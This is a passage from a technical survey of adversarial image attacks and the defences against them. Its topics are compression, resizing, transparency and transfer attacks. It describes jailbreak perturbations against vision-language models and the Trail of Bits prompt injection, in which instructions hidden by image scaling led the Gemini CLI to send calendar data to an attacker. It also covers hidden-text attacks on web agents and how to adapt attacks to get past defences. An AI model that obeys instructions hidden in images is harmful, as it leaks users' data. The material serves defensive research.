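Das and colleagues retrained the network on compressed images to counter the damage from compression, producing nine versions for qualities from 100 down to 20. The retrained networks generally did better on compressed images, especially at low qualities, and recovered some of the accuracy lost to attacks. They then combined these networks into an ensemble. The attacker in these experiments knew the original network but computed the perturbation without accounting for compression, so the results do not show how well the defence would work against an adaptive attack.

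Aydemir and colleagues compared JPEG with JPEG2000, a later format that does not split the image into blocks, using 1,000 ImageNet pictures and the Inception v3 network. With each format at the strongest compression their tools allowed, accuracy under a one-step attack of 5/255 rose from 22.1% to 47.5% with JPEG and to 63.4% with JPEG2000. But when they matched the two formats for distortion, neither was consistently better. JPEG2000's advantage therefore seems to come mainly from the fact that it can compress a file further before the picture becomes unrecognisable.

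### Measurements from 2026

Some recent attacks on larger models almost always fail after mild compression, while others almost always succeed even after severe compression. In *Seeing No Evil*, Li, Ren and Zhu (2026) altered an image so that Qwen-VL, a model that reads pictures and text, would answer harmful requests it should refuse. The attack succeeded on 92% of the 100 requests in JailbreakBench, but on only 6% after JPEG compression at either quality 90 or quality 50. A simpler attack fell from 61% to 5% at quality 90 and 6% at quality 50. Since much heavier compression did not lower the success rates further, 6% may be close to the rate at which Qwen-VL answers these requests without any attack.

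The same perturbation still succeeded 91% of the time after Li and colleagues added mild random noise, and 85% of the time after they increased brightness and contrast by 10%. Success fell to 9% after a slight blur, and to 10% after they shrank the image to 90% of its size and enlarged it again. Blurring and resizing remove fine detail much as JPEG does, whereas random noise leaves the perturbation in place. This fits the shuffling experiment by Dziugaite and colleagues.

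*MissClick* reports a similarly large drop in attack success for models that locate where to click on a screenshot. Its targeted attack, which must make the click land inside an element the attacker chose, succeeded in 44.86% of attempts against OS-Atlas and 62.67% against UGround. JPEG compression at quality 75 reduced those rates to 4.55% and 3.75%. The untargeted attack, which only needs the click to miss the right element, kept more of its success, with rates of 19.61% and 16.83% after compression.

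Compression itself caused some of those remaining misses. It lowered OS-Atlas's accuracy on clean screenshots from 84.20% to 79.25%, so at least 63 of the 1,071 tasks the model had completed correctly failed after compression without any attack. If the same tasks also failed under attack, they account for almost 6 of the 19.61 percentage points.

*MissClick* limited its perturbation to 16/255, which is larger than the changes that JPEG had failed to undo in 2016. The difference may lie in how the attackers computed their perturbations. The 2016 experiment took a single gradient step and tried to cause any error, while *MissClick* took 100 steps. More steps can fit a perturbation closely to one model and one exact input. Figures from Aydemir and colleagues partly support this explanation. Moderate JPEG compression raised accuracy by 44 percentage points against an iterated attack of 15/255,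 but by only 21 points against a one-step attack of 10/255 and 5 points against one of 20/255. The iterated attack lost little of its effect under milder compression, so the pattern does not hold at every JPEG quality.

The third attack, DURA, does not limit how much each pixel may change. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) introduces DURA, which places a patch in view of a robot arm's camera. An image-generating model reshapes an ordinary picture into a patch that looks natural but pushes the robot towards an action the attacker has chosen. The researchers tested it in simulation on OpenVLA and π₀-FAST, two models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. Even at JPEG quality 10, the robots failed their tasks in 90% and 100% of runs respectively. Without a patch or compression, they failed in about 23% and 14%.

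"Success" here means any failed run, whatever the cause. An ordinary picture in the same position raised the failure rates to 39.5% and 20.8%, and those rates are a fairer comparison. Compression at quality 10 is also severe enough to cause some failures by itself, and the baseline runs used uncompressed images. Han and colleagues therefore measured how often the robot's individual movements matched the attacker's chosen action. In most tests this share stayed close to its level without compression, and it fell most on OpenVLA under the strongest settings. So the patch was still steering the robots, but the 90% figure probably overstates the patch's effect.

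None of the three attacks had been optimised to survive compression. DURA's robustness probably comes from the size and smoothness of its changes. A patch that alters pixels by 100 grey levels can shift a coefficient by up to 800, whereas the quantisation step for the lowest horizontal frequency is 55 at quality 10. Han and colleagues also found that their patches contained fewer fine, noisy textures than those of earlier attacks, so more of the change should lie in the frequencies that JPEG preserves.

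### How attackers account for compression

JPEG compression includes a rounding step. Rounding is constant between jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. An attacker who applies the chain rule exactly gets a zero gradient with respect to the uploaded image and can't use it to choose how to change the image.

The straight-through method gets around this by ignoring the staircase when computing the gradient. Athalye and colleagues consider any preprocessing g whose output looks much like its input, so that g(x) ≈ x. They then approximate its gradient by that of a function that changes nothing:

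∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at g(x)

The attacker compresses and decompresses the current image with the real encoder, computes the gradient at the decompressed version, and uses that gradient to update the image from before compression.

For example, suppose a coefficient starts at zero with a step of 11, and the model would make a mistake if the decoded value were 11. The true gradient is zero, but the straight-through gradient indicates that the coefficient should rise, so the attacker increases it to 2, then 4, then 6. The decoded value stays at zero for the first two updates and jumps to 11 at the third, because 6 is more than half a step. The small updates accumulate because the attacker keeps the uncompressed image between rounds.

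The method can also waste part of the permitted perturbation on changes that compression will erase. At quality 50, the gradient can keep pointing towards an increase in the highest-frequency coefficient, even though a limit of 2 grey levels per pixel makes it impossible to raise that coefficient from zero to 49.5.

A better approximation of rounding can reduce this waste. In 2017, Richard Shin and Dawn Song proposed a differentiable version of JPEG that replaces the staircase with a curve. The curve adds r³ to the rounded value, where r is the original value minus the rounded value, so its slope is 3r². A coefficient of 2 with a step of 99 gives r ≈ 0.02 and a slope of about 0.001. A coefficient of 5 with a step of 11 gives r ≈ 0.45 and a slope of about 0.62. The gradient therefore gives more weight to coefficients near a rounding boundary, where a small change can have a large effect.

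Athalye and colleagues generalised the straight-through method into backward pass differentiable approximation. The attacker runs the real step in the forward pass but, if that step has no useful gradient, computes the gradient through any differentiable approximation of it. Against two of the defences they studied, using the approximation in the forward pass too made the attack either completely ineffective or many times less effective. The approximate gradients are slightly wrong, so the method often needs more iterations.

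The attacker also needs to know the compression settings, but these are often easy to find. A JPEG file contains its quantisation table, so anyone who can download the processed copy of a photo can read the table. If the service varies its settings, the attacker can average the gradient over a range of quality settings, as Athalye and colleagues did for randomised defences. An attacker without access to gradients can use queries instead.

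Rounding still limits these methods. In the flat grey block, no method can make a change of 2 grey levels survive in the highest frequency at quality 50. But an adaptive attacker can put the whole perturbation into components that do survive. The combined defence that Athalye and colleagues reduced to 0% accuracy included JPEG compression. The low success rates in *Seeing No Evil* and *MissClick* therefore apply to an attacker who ignores compression, and *MissClick* states that its results do not establish robustness against one who accounts for it.

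### When compression makes an attack easier

Compression can also help an attacker who acts after it. *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026) compares attacks made before and after compression on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 categories. A standard network classified 79.26% of the unaltered pictures correctly. A one-step attack reduced this to 23.38%, and compressing the attacked pictures raised it to 45.86%. When the attack came after compression, accuracy was 8.46%.

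They explain the difference through the classification margin, which is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label. Lossy compression before an attack removes details that the network uses, so the margin tends to shrink and a smaller perturbation is enough to make it negative. Compression after an attack can have the opposite effect because it may remove the parts of the perturbation that caused the misclassification.

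To test this, the researchers took 100 correctly classified images and sampled a 61 by 61 grid of variations around each one, with one axis following the gradient and the other a random direction. As they lowered the JPEG quality from 95 to 10, the network classified fewer of the variations correctly and the average margin fell.

The size of the amplification is much less certain. The paper's listed default settings allow a perturbation of 0.02 for the attack after compression but only 0.01 for the ordinary one-step attack, on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper also gives two different accuracies, 23.4% and 10.03%, for the ordinary attack on the same network at the same stated limit. With equal limits for both attacks, compressing first lowered accuracy from 42.10% to 38.20% at a limit of 0.02, and from 4.50% to 3.80% at 0.08. These gaps are far smaller than in the main comparison, and they narrow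 as the limit grows, although the paper describes them as widening.

The effect was larger for six networks trained to resist adversarial examples. At a limit of 8/255, compression before the one-step attack reduced their accuracy by a further 7 to 9 percentage points. Some of this drop may reflect the networks' difficulty with compressed images. On ImageNet, heavy JPEG compression without any attack lowered one network's accuracy from 67.28% to 54.67%. The retraining results of Das and colleagues suggest that a network trained on compressed images would lose less accuracy.

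The paper's mathematical argument is also inconclusive. It uses a bound on how fast the network's scores can change to derive the maximum perturbation that the network can withstand. Such a bound gives only a lower limit on that maximum, because it rules out errors from smaller perturbations but doesn't show that larger ones cause errors.

An ordinary user who uploads a photo can alter it only before the service compresses it, and in this experiment compression undid part of the damage. Such a user would need another way to exploit compression, such as designing an image that looks harmless until the service compresses or shrinks it.

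### Photo-sharing platforms

Photos on social platforms often go through several rounds of compression. If the 8 by 8 blocks stay aligned, the strongest round has most of the effect. In the worked example, the left–right change of 14.5 becomes 14 when a phone saves the picture at quality 90, then 11 when a platform saves it at quality 50, and stays at 11 if it is saved at quality 50 again. The checkerboard remains after the phone's compression but disappears when a platform saves the picture at quality 75. If the platform resizes the picture between rounds, or crops it by a number of pixels that isn't a multiple of 8, the blocks no longer line up and the new coefficients round differently.

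Much of the research on whether perturbations survive compression comes from people who want to protect photos. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods for altering a portrait before posting it so that face-recognition services fail to identify the person. Two early tools, Fawkes and LowKey, use several surrogate models to compute a perturbation that moves the face's numerical description towards that of a decoy identity. This is technically a transfer attack, although the person carrying it out is trying to protect themselves.

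The platform may then re-encode the photo before it reaches any recognition system. Zhang and colleagues report that JPEG recompression and blind face restoration both erase raw pixel noise. Blind face restoration reconstructs a clear face from a poor picture without knowing what degraded it. It may be harder to withstand than JPEG because it can replace details with those of a typical face, while a JPEG encoder can only round what is already in the picture.

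Later methods therefore move the perturbation into frequency bands that survive processing. Others make it stronger in parts of the picture where it is likely to last and hard to see. Some replace hidden noise with visible changes to the person's appearance, such as digital make-up. Zhang and colleagues find that these changes resist simple noise removal because they are part of the picture's natural content. The same property may partly explain why DURA's natural-looking patches resist JPEG compression.

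It is harder to judge how well these methods work on real platforms. Zhang and colleagues point out that the methods' robustness is hard to compare because researchers test them with different models, data and processing. Most tests also assume an opponent who adapts little or not at all, but a recognition service that knows about the protection can apply stronger restoration, learn to detect the pattern or switch to another model.

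Someone who perturbs a photo to protect it is in a weaker position than someone attacking an upload service. The owner has to choose the perturbation before posting and cannot change it in copies that others have already downloaded, even if a new restoration tool appears years later. An attacker can often see whether an uploaded image worked, adjust it to survive the compression and try again.

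## Resizing and cropping, as obstacle and as means of attack

Resizing usually removes far more from an uploaded photograph than JPEG compression does, because a phone picture has millions of pixels and many classifiers accept only 224 by 224 pixels. It destroys most of a perturbation made without accounting for it. But if an attacker knows exactly how the service shrinks images, they can upload a picture that becomes a different one when resized.

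### Cropping and resizing as linear maps

Write the pixels of one colour channel as a long column of numbers, x. Cropping and the common resizing methods then all have the form

x_small = M x

where M is a fixed table with one row for each pixel of the small image and one column for each pixel of the large one. Each row lists how much every large-image pixel contributes to one small-image pixel. For cropping, a row has a single 1, at the position of the pixel it keeps, and zeros everywhere else.

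Nearest-neighbour resizing also has a single 1 in each row. It places a coarse grid of sampling positions over the large image, copies the pixel closest to each position and ignores the others. Bilinear resizing takes a weighted average of the 2 by 2 block of pixels around each position, so each row has four non-zero weights. Bicubic resizing uses a 4 by 4 block, which gives sixteen weights. Some libraries widen these blocks when they shrink an image, which matters a great deal for security.

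If a service shrinks an image from 1,024 by 1,024 pixels to 224 by 224, nearest-neighbour resizing keeps 4.8% of the original pixels. Bilinear resizing, which reads a 2 by 2 block for each output pixel, uses 19% of them, and bicubic resizing, which reads a 4 by 4 block, uses 77%.

If an attacker spreads a perturbation evenly over the large image, nearest-neighbour resizing discards 95% of the changed pixels. The surviving part has √0.048, or 22%, of the original Euclidean norm. An attacker who doesn't know about the resizing should therefore need a perturbation about 4.6 times as large.

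Sitawarin and colleagues attacked an ImageNet classifier with methods that use only the predicted label. With no preprocessing, one method caused errors with perturbations whose Euclidean norm averaged 3.6, for pixel values between 0 and 1. When the service shrank the image from 1,024 to 224 pixels wide by nearest neighbour, the same method needed an average norm of 16.5. The norm grew by almost exactly the factor by which the width shrank. The method needed only 3.7 when the researchers restricted it to the pixels that the resizing keeps. For a crop from 256 to 224 pixels, attacks that ignored the crop needed perturbations 8 to 16% larger, close to the 14% that the ratio of widths predicts.

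### The smallest change that produces a chosen small image

The attacker can also work backwards. They choose the small image y that the model should receive and look for the smallest change δ to the large image x that produces it:

M(x + δ) = y, or equivalently Mδ = y − Mx

In the 1,024-pixel example there are 50,176 equations and more than a million unknowns, so many changes satisfy them. The one with the smallest Euclidean norm is

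δ = M⁺(y − Mx), with M⁺ = Mᵀ(MMᵀ)⁻¹

M⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of M, and this formula for it holds when no row of M is a linear combination of the others. Any other solution equals δ plus a pattern that M maps to zero. That pattern is at right angles to δ, so adding it makes the change larger without affecting the small image.

For example, take a row of eight pixels that all have the value 100. A service shrinks the row to two pixels, and the attacker wants these to be 180 and 40 instead of 100 and 100. The small image must therefore change by 80 and −60. The result depends on how the service weights the four pixels behind each output pixel:

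| Weights on each group of four | Change to the first four pixels | Change to the last four pixels | Euclidean norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 0 (nearest neighbour) | 0, 0, 80, 0 | 0, 0, −60, 0 | 100 |
| 0, ½, ½, 0 (bilinear) | 0, 80, 80, 0 | 0, −60, −60, 0 | 141 |
| ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ (plain average) | 80, 80, 80, 80 | −60, −60, −60, −60 | 200 |

With nearest neighbour, the attacker changes only two of the eight pixels, which might look like specks of noise in a real photograph. The plain average forces the attacker to change the row to 180, 180, 180, 180, 40, 40, 40, 40, which is an enlarged copy of the target.

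The formula ignores the limits on pixel values. If a bilinear sampling position lies closer to one pixel than the other, the weights might be ¾ and ¼. To raise the output from 100 to 250, the formula sets the closer pixel to 280, but an 8-bit image can't exceed 255, so the attacker has to set that pixel to 255 and the other to 235.

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, included these limits in the first automated attack of this kind. They searched for the smallest change that keeps every pixel in range and brings every pixel of the small image within a set tolerance of the target. They also exploited the fact that common libraries shrink an image in one direction and then the other, so that

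X_small = L X R

where X is the image as a grid, L combines its rows and R combines its columns. For the 1,024-pixel image, L and R have 229,376 entries each, whereas M would have about 53 billion. The attacker can then solve many small problems, one column or row at a time, with a slight loss of precision.

### Aliasing, and why smoothing exposes the hidden picture

A coarse grid of samples cannot represent a fine pattern. If a program keeps every fourth column of a picture whose columns alternate between black and white, the result is solid black or solid white. Engineers call this error aliasing. According to the Nyquist–Shannon theorem, avoiding it requires a sampling rate of at least twice the highest frequency in the picture.

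*Adversarial Preprocessing* (Quiring, Klein and colleagues, 2020) explained the attack by Xiao and colleagues as deliberate aliasing. The attacker adds a fine pattern that looks like faint noise at full size. The pattern lines up with the pixels that resizing samples, so the resized image shows a different picture.

The standard remedy is to smooth the image before sampling it. Averaging turns the black and white columns into an even grey, which is what a person would see from a distance. Quiring and colleagues derived a simple test of whether a method smooths enough. If it reads a block σ pixels wide for each output pixel and shrinks the image by a factor β in each direction, the share of pixels it uses is at most

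(σ/β)²

When σ is smaller than β, some pixels never affect the result, and the attacker can leave them unchanged to preserve the image's original appearance. Because σ is often fixed, the attacker can reduce the share of pixels that do affect the result by uploading a larger image. A scaling method should also weight the pixels in each block evenly, since pixels with tiny weights are almost as useful to the attacker as unused ones.

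Quiring and colleagues read the source code of three popular libraries. In OpenCV 4.1 and TensorFlow 1.14, nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic resizing computed each output pixel from a block of source pixels 1, 2 and 4 pixels wide, however much the image shrank. Pillow 6.0 widened its bilinear blocks to 2β and its bicubic blocks to 4β, where β is the ratio of the original size to the new size. When an image shrank from 1,024 to 224 pixels, bilinear resizing therefore covered 2 pixels in each direction in OpenCV and about 9 in Pillow. All three libraries also offered area scaling, which takes the unweighted average of a block β pixels wide.

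Pillow's blocks overlap, which makes the attacker's task even harder. When Pillow shrinks four pixels to two, the weights for the first output are 3/7, 3/7, 1/7 and 0, and the weights for the second are the same in reverse order. Suppose all four pixels are 100 and the attacker again wants 180 and 40. The formula gives about 222, 187, 36 and −5. The two middle pixels contribute to both outputs, so the outer ones have to go past the target values. The change has a norm of 193, compared with 141 for a plain average of each pair, and no image can contain the −5 because it is darker than black.

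### Attacks on image classifiers

*Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2017) described the idea before the optimisation was developed. In its example, shrinking a 4 by 4 image to 2 by 2 using nearest-neighbour scaling leaves three quarters of the original pixels free for a decoy.

Xiao and colleagues automated the process for realistic photographs. In one example, they altered a 672 by 224 pixel picture of a sheep so that it became a picture of a wolf when the Caffe framework shrank it to 224 by 224. The classifier labelled it "white wolf". The attack worked against the default resizing method of all three frameworks they tested.

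The researchers then attacked commercial image-recognition services from Microsoft Azure, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent. None of the four published its resizing method, but they inferred it from the answers to at most 150 test images. They hid the same sheep in 935 photographs from 17 other categories. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent gave "sheep" or "goat" as the top label for every one. Azure returns several kinds of description, and its tags included "sheep" with a confidence above 0.9 for more than 60% of the images. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent confirmed the problem, and Microsoft acknowledged it.

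This attacker doesn't need the model's weights or gradients, because the attack uses only t in f(t(x)). The model f correctly identifies the picture it receives, so training it to resist adversarial examples would not help. The same method can also corrupt training data, because a person who checks the labels sees a sheep while the model is trained on a picture of a wolf.

Xiao and colleagues describe several obstacles to hiding a target image in a larger one that the service will shrink. If the service crops or filters the image first, the attacker has to know the details and compensate for them. The large image must have enough spare pixels. Brightness also matters, because a black target hidden in a white photograph leaves visible dark dots.

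The target can be a slightly altered version of the original picture rather than a completely different one. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (2021) considers weaknesses in the resizing and the classifier together, and Sitawarin and colleagues take a similar approach. They first find a slightly perturbed small image that the model gets wrong, then use the pseudo-inverse to compute the smallest change to the large image that produces it when resized. With bilinear resizing from 1,024 to 224 pixels, this reduced the average perturbation norm from 25.5 to 6.0.

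Smoothing offers much less protection here, because averaging preserves a small change that is the same across a whole block. The Euclidean norm of the change grows with block size, but no pixel has to change by more than the corresponding pixel in the small image. By contrast, hiding a wolf may require changing the whole block by a hundred levels or more.

### How well smoothing and reconstruction work

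Quiring and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if people saw just the original picture before shrinking and the classifier recognised the target afterwards. They tested 600 pairs of ImageNet photographs, shrinking them by factors of 2 to 10, and showed a selection of the attack images to 36 people.

The classifier nearly always recognised the target, and even with Pillow the success rate never fell below 87%. Human participants missed most of the hidden pictures with OpenCV and TensorFlow once the image shrank by a factor of more than 5, but they noticed the hidden picture every time with Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods.

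The researchers also designed attacks against the safer methods. Against Pillow, they allowed large changes to only two pixels per block in each direction and limited the rest to 10 grey levels. None of the attacks on bilinear resizing reached the target, and only one of 120 succeeded against bicubic resizing, leaving obvious traces. Against area scaling, they tried both small changes to every pixel and extreme changes to a few. The classifier recognised the target in all cases, but the attacks had largely overwritten the original picture. The typical change was about 95 grey levels with the first strategy and 118 with the second, far above the 14 or so that the researchers regarded as a close match. Choosing an original that already resembled the target did not help enough to hide the attack.

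Area scaling averages the altered pixels into the result instead of removing them, so the model may no longer classify the image as a wolf but may still misclassify the sheep. Quiring and colleagues therefore proposed a filter that identifies the pixels a given scaling method will read and replaces each one with the median of nearby pixels that the method ignores. The filter stopped every standard attack and restored the original prediction in at least 99.6% of cases. On unaltered images, at least 98.9% of predictions stayed the same.

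An attacker who knows about the filter has to alter the neighbouring pixels too. The filter worked until the attacker could change about 40% of the pixels in each window, and changing 20% already left clear traces. These results give good reason to think services can prevent hidden pictures of this kind. This protection depends on a person or program examining the full-size image, because both area scaling and Pillow let a visible target through.

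Software can also check images for these attacks. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) reports detection methods that reliably catch attacks that replace the entire scaled-down image, even when the attacker adapts. The methods also performed strongly when the attack changed only minor parts of the image.

### Hidden instructions for models that read images

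A vision-language model takes both pictures and text as input and can read words in a picture, so an attacker may want to hide a sentence in the picture instead of a wolf. Prompt injection means placing instructions in content that a language model reads, hoping the model will follow them as if they came from its user.

In August 2025, the security company Trail of Bits demonstrated such attacks on several Google products in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*. These included the Gemini command-line tool (Gemini CLI), Gemini's web interface and programming interface, the developer console Vertex AI Studio, and Google Assistant on an Android phone. The attack also worked on Genspark, an AI agent from another company.

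The images contained large dark areas. Bicubic resizing gives some pixels in each block much more weight than others, so slightly brightening those pixels changes the shrunken image more noticeably than the full-size one. The researchers used this to make the dark background turn red after shrinking while the letters stayed black. They first had to work out each product's resizing method, using test patterns such as checkerboards and concentric circles.

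In the most serious case, a user gave the Gemini CLI a harmless-looking image. The tool showed no preview of the shrunken version, which contained instructions to use Zapier, a service that connects applications. The model followed them and sent data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address. The attack depended on the default configuration for the Zapier connection, which contained "trust=True" and so let the Gemini CLI approve every use of the connected tools without asking the user.

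The demonstrations show that the weakness existed in widely used products, but Trail of Bits gives no success rates. In *Chameleon*, Zeeshan and Satti (2025) tried to measure how much an attacker gains from feedback. Their program alters a large image, submits it to Gemini 2.5 Flash, scores the reply and adjusts the image again. The paper's summary reports success in 84.5% of attempts, compared with 32.1% for attacks that don't adapt.

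The detailed results do not match this summary. They give success rates of 87% and 91% for two search methods, with 100 trials each, and include no results for the static attacks. The experiment used one model and 20 images. The paper calls the changes imperceptible, but they averaged about 18 to 22 grey levels and reached about 56, and no people judged the images.

It is also unclear what the attack achieved, so the 84.5% figure is weak evidence about prompt injection. The search starts from random noise in images of 4,368 by 4,368 pixels, which have 57 million colour values, and uses an average of 12 to 16 queries. So few answers could hardly guide it to a legible sentence. The paper also counts unintended classifications and responses as manipulated decisions, so some successes may be confused answers rather than obeyed instructions.

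### Text that appears when fine detail disappears

Shrinking an image can change what it appears to show even without aliasing. For instance, a photograph of dense leaves might contain large letters formed only by slightly lighter and darker regions. At full size, the leaves distract from the letters, but shrinking the image averages out the leaves while the letters remain.

In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator to hide instructions in textured scenes so that they are readable only when the picture is shrunk. They tested whether a separate model, Qwen2.5-VL, could read each picture at 512 by 512 and at 64 by 64 pixels. They kept the pictures it could read only at the smaller size and used them for further training.

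The researchers then tested 300 new images on four commercial models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini 3 Flash. An attack counted as successful if the model did not report the hidden text at 512 pixels but did report it after the image was shrunk. This criterion does not require the text to be invisible to people.

| Size after shrinking from 512 pixels | Shrinking factor | Average success rate |
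|---|---|---|
| 64 | 8 | 58.75% |
| 128 | 4 | 17.68% |
| 224 | 2.3 | 6.85% |
| 336 | 1.5 | 5.60% |

Zhao and colleagues describe the 64-pixel setting as a controlled stress test. They shrank the images themselves, to one sixty-fourth of the original pixels, and do not assume that deployed models work at that size. At 224 pixels, a common size for image classifiers, no model exceeded 10.7%. Every image started at 512 pixels, so the final size and the shrinking factor changed together. The experiment therefore does not show whether a 4,096-pixel image would still work if a service shrank it by a factor of 8 to 512.

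The rates also cannot be compared with *Chameleon*'s, because the two papers use different images, models and definitions of success. In a further test, web-browsing agents acted on the hidden text in about 4% of cases, though they noticed it far more often.

Smoothing should not stop this attack, because the letters lie in the coarse detail that smoothing preserves. This matched the results on a separate set of 100 images, where the attack succeeded 68% of the time without a defence and 67% with area scaling. A median filter, a blur, JPEG compression and random masking made no meaningful difference either.

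Zhao and colleagues instead proposed ScaleGuard, which reads the image at 512 pixels and in nine smaller versions, made by applying three resizing methods at each of three sizes. It rejects the image if text consistently appears in the small versions but is missing from the large one.

The ScaleGuard defence reduced the success rate on 70 images from 61.4% to 24.3% against attackers who ignored it. The researchers then gave the attacker access to the detector and one round of training on images that had evaded it. On 40 images with new prompts, the success rate was 42.5% without ScaleGuard and 15.0% with it.

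ScaleGuard rejected 27.5% of the adapting attacker's images, down from 40.0%. The final rate was still lower because the retrained attack was weaker to begin with. A determined attacker would train for more than one round.

ScaleGuard rejected none of the harmless images in the two tests, 70 in the first and 40 in the second. Zero rejections out of 70 is still compatible with a true rejection rate of about 4%, which would be a nuisance for a busy service. The measured attack success rates depend heavily on the rule for deciding whether a model has read the text. Under a stricter rule, the attack succeeded on 15.7% of the first 70 images without the defence and 5.7% with it.

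### Camouflage and transparency

Some services check uploads for adversarial examples before preprocessing them. Zou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CAA*, designed an attack that passes such a check and takes effect after preprocessing. It adds a coarse perturbation that causes the misclassification and a fine one that counteracts it while the image is at full size. Shrinking or JPEG compression removes much of the fine perturbation and leaves the coarse one.

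A block of four pixels shows the principle. If the attacker raises all four by 2 levels and also adds 4, −4, 4 and −4, the pixels change by 6, −2, 6 and −2. Averaging the block leaves only the increase of 2.

Zou and colleagues did not assume that the attacker knows the exact settings, so they trained the coarse perturbation under many degrees of shrinking and compression. Against models trained to resist adversarial examples, the camouflage worked in more than 84% of cases on average before preprocessing. After preprocessing, the average attack success rate was 96.3%. Unlike with the hidden wolf, a person sees nearly the same picture before and after preprocessing, so the mismatch is between the checking software and the model. JPEG compression, which defeated many of the simpler attacks on uploads, activates this one.

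The viewer and the model can also see different pictures without any resizing. Formats such as PNG and WebP can store an opacity for each pixel, known as the alpha channel. An image viewer uses it to blend the pixel with the background:

seen = A · v + (1 − A) · B

Here v is the stored brightness, A is the opacity and B is the brightness of the background, all between 0 and 1. Many image-recognition systems discard A and pass only v to the model.

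*AlphaDog* (Xia and Chen, 2025) exploits this difference. On a white background, a black pixel with an opacity of 0.5 looks the same to a person as a mid-grey pixel with an opacity of 1, but the model receives the first as black and the second as grey. An attacker can choose one picture for the viewer and another for the model, then solve the equation for the opacity, A, at every pixel. Since A must lie between 0 and 1, the viewer's picture has to be at least as light everywhere as the model's.

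Xia and Chen tested 6,500 images on 100 systems, 80 open-source and 20 in the cloud, and found that 98 discarded the alpha channel. In one example, people saw a speed limit of 20 while ChatGPT's vision model read 75. The attack requires no queries and no knowledge of the model. They report a 100% success rate across all the systems, although their explanation applies directly only to the 98 that discarded the alpha channel.

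The attack works only on greyscale pictures or grey parts of colour pictures, because one opacity value cannot control three colours independently. It also depends on the background colour the viewer uses. The Windows 10 Photos application uses a dark grey of about 0.25. Against that background, the two pixels in the example would have brightnesses of 0.13 and 0.5, and the hidden picture would start to show. A service can remove the mismatch by blending every upload with a fixed background and using the result for both the viewer and the model. Xia and Chen also built a detector that uses the distribution of pixel brightnesses, and it caught all their attack images.

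### Giving people and models the same picture

Trail of Bits advises services to limit the dimensions of uploads instead of shrinking them. This removes the resizing step, but only if the model can accept images of different sizes. Xiao and colleagues considered rejecting every image that doesn't match the model's input size and found this practical for fixed sensors but not for websites that accept users' photographs. A looser limit still helps against aliasing. For example, if a service shrinks images for a 224-pixel model using bilinear interpolation that reads blocks 2 pixels wide, limiting uploads to 448 pixels per side keeps the shrinking factor at 2 or below, which leaves the attacker few pixels that the resizing ignores.

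If a service has to shrink images, Trail of Bits recommends showing the user what the model will receive, including in command-line tools. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size image instead, which made the attack harder to notice. A preview of the model input would reveal a hidden wolf, text that emerges from leaves, or a picture stored behind transparency, but not the small perturbations of Zou and colleagues. A preview also doesn't help when an automatic content filter runs with no one watching. In those cases, the service can run its detector on the image after all resizing and compression, so that the detector and the model at least receive the same pixels.

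According to Trail of Bits, limiting what the model may do is a stronger defence than any of these. Text in an image should not be able to trigger a sensitive action unless the user explicitly confirms it. In the Gemini CLI case, such a confirmation would have given the user a chance to stop the calendar data from being sent out, even after the hidden instruction had reached the model.

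## Attacking without gradients through unknown preprocessing

An attacker who cannot get a model's weights cannot compute its gradients directly. They can instead compute the attack on a surrogate model and hope that it transfers, or query the target and infer from its outputs how to change the image. Unknown preprocessing weakens both methods, but queries can also reveal what the preprocessing is.

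### Transfer from a surrogate

Transfer attacks can work because models trained on similar pictures tend to respond to similar features. But the perturbation may depend on quirks of the surrogate that the target doesn't share. Attackers therefore often combine several surrogates and randomly crop the image at each step, which favours changes that work on many models and at many positions.

In *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) used five public image encoders, which turn a picture into numbers that describe its content. They altered 1,000 photographs, changing each pixel value by at most 16/255, to move the encoders' description of each photograph towards that of an unrelated target picture. They started with coarse versions of the target and added finer detail later. The models under attack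 then described the altered picture and the target picture in one sentence each, and another language model scored the similarity of the two sentences from 0 to 1.

When scores above 0.5 counted as successes, the attack succeeded on 92.5% of images against GPT-4o, 60.8% against GPT-5.4 and 76.5% against Claude 4.7. An earlier method, M-Attack, had a success rate of 23.0% against GPT-5.4. With the threshold at 0.8, the new attack's rates fell to 54.3%, 17.7% and 30.7%. The altered images therefore often conveyed the target's general subject but much less often its details.

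JPEG compression reduced the average success rate of Wang and colleagues' attack on four open models from 88.6% to 70.1%, a far smaller loss than in *Seeing No Evil*, where mild compression almost completely defeated an attack on Qwen-VL. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference from earlier transfer attacks to the coarse structure of their perturbations, which compression preserves better than fine noise.

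### Learning from scores and labels

If a service returns confidence scores, an attacker can measure the gradient by making small changes to the input. In the earlier four-pixel classifier, with the score 2a − b + c − 3d, brightening a by 0.01 raises the score by 0.02, so the weight on a is 2. One query for the original and one for each pixel give the whole gradient. For an image with 150,528 values, this would take 150,529 queries, so practical attacks test only a sample of the values or change many at once.

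A service that returns only the label reveals much less, because most small changes to the input don't change the label. Label-only attacks therefore work close to the decision boundary, where a small change can flip it. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) describes a standard example, designed to need fewer queries than its predecessors.

The attack starts from an image the model already gets wrong, such as the original mixed with enough random noise. The attacker blends this image with the original in different proportions, halving the range each time, until the result lies just on the wrong side of the boundary. From this point x, they send B probes, each moved a small distance δ in a random direction u_b. They record φ = +1 if the model gets a probe wrong and −1 if it gets it right. The estimated direction is

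g = (1/B) Σ φ(x + δu_b) u_b

The sum adds the directions that led to errors and subtracts the others, so g points roughly away from the correct label.

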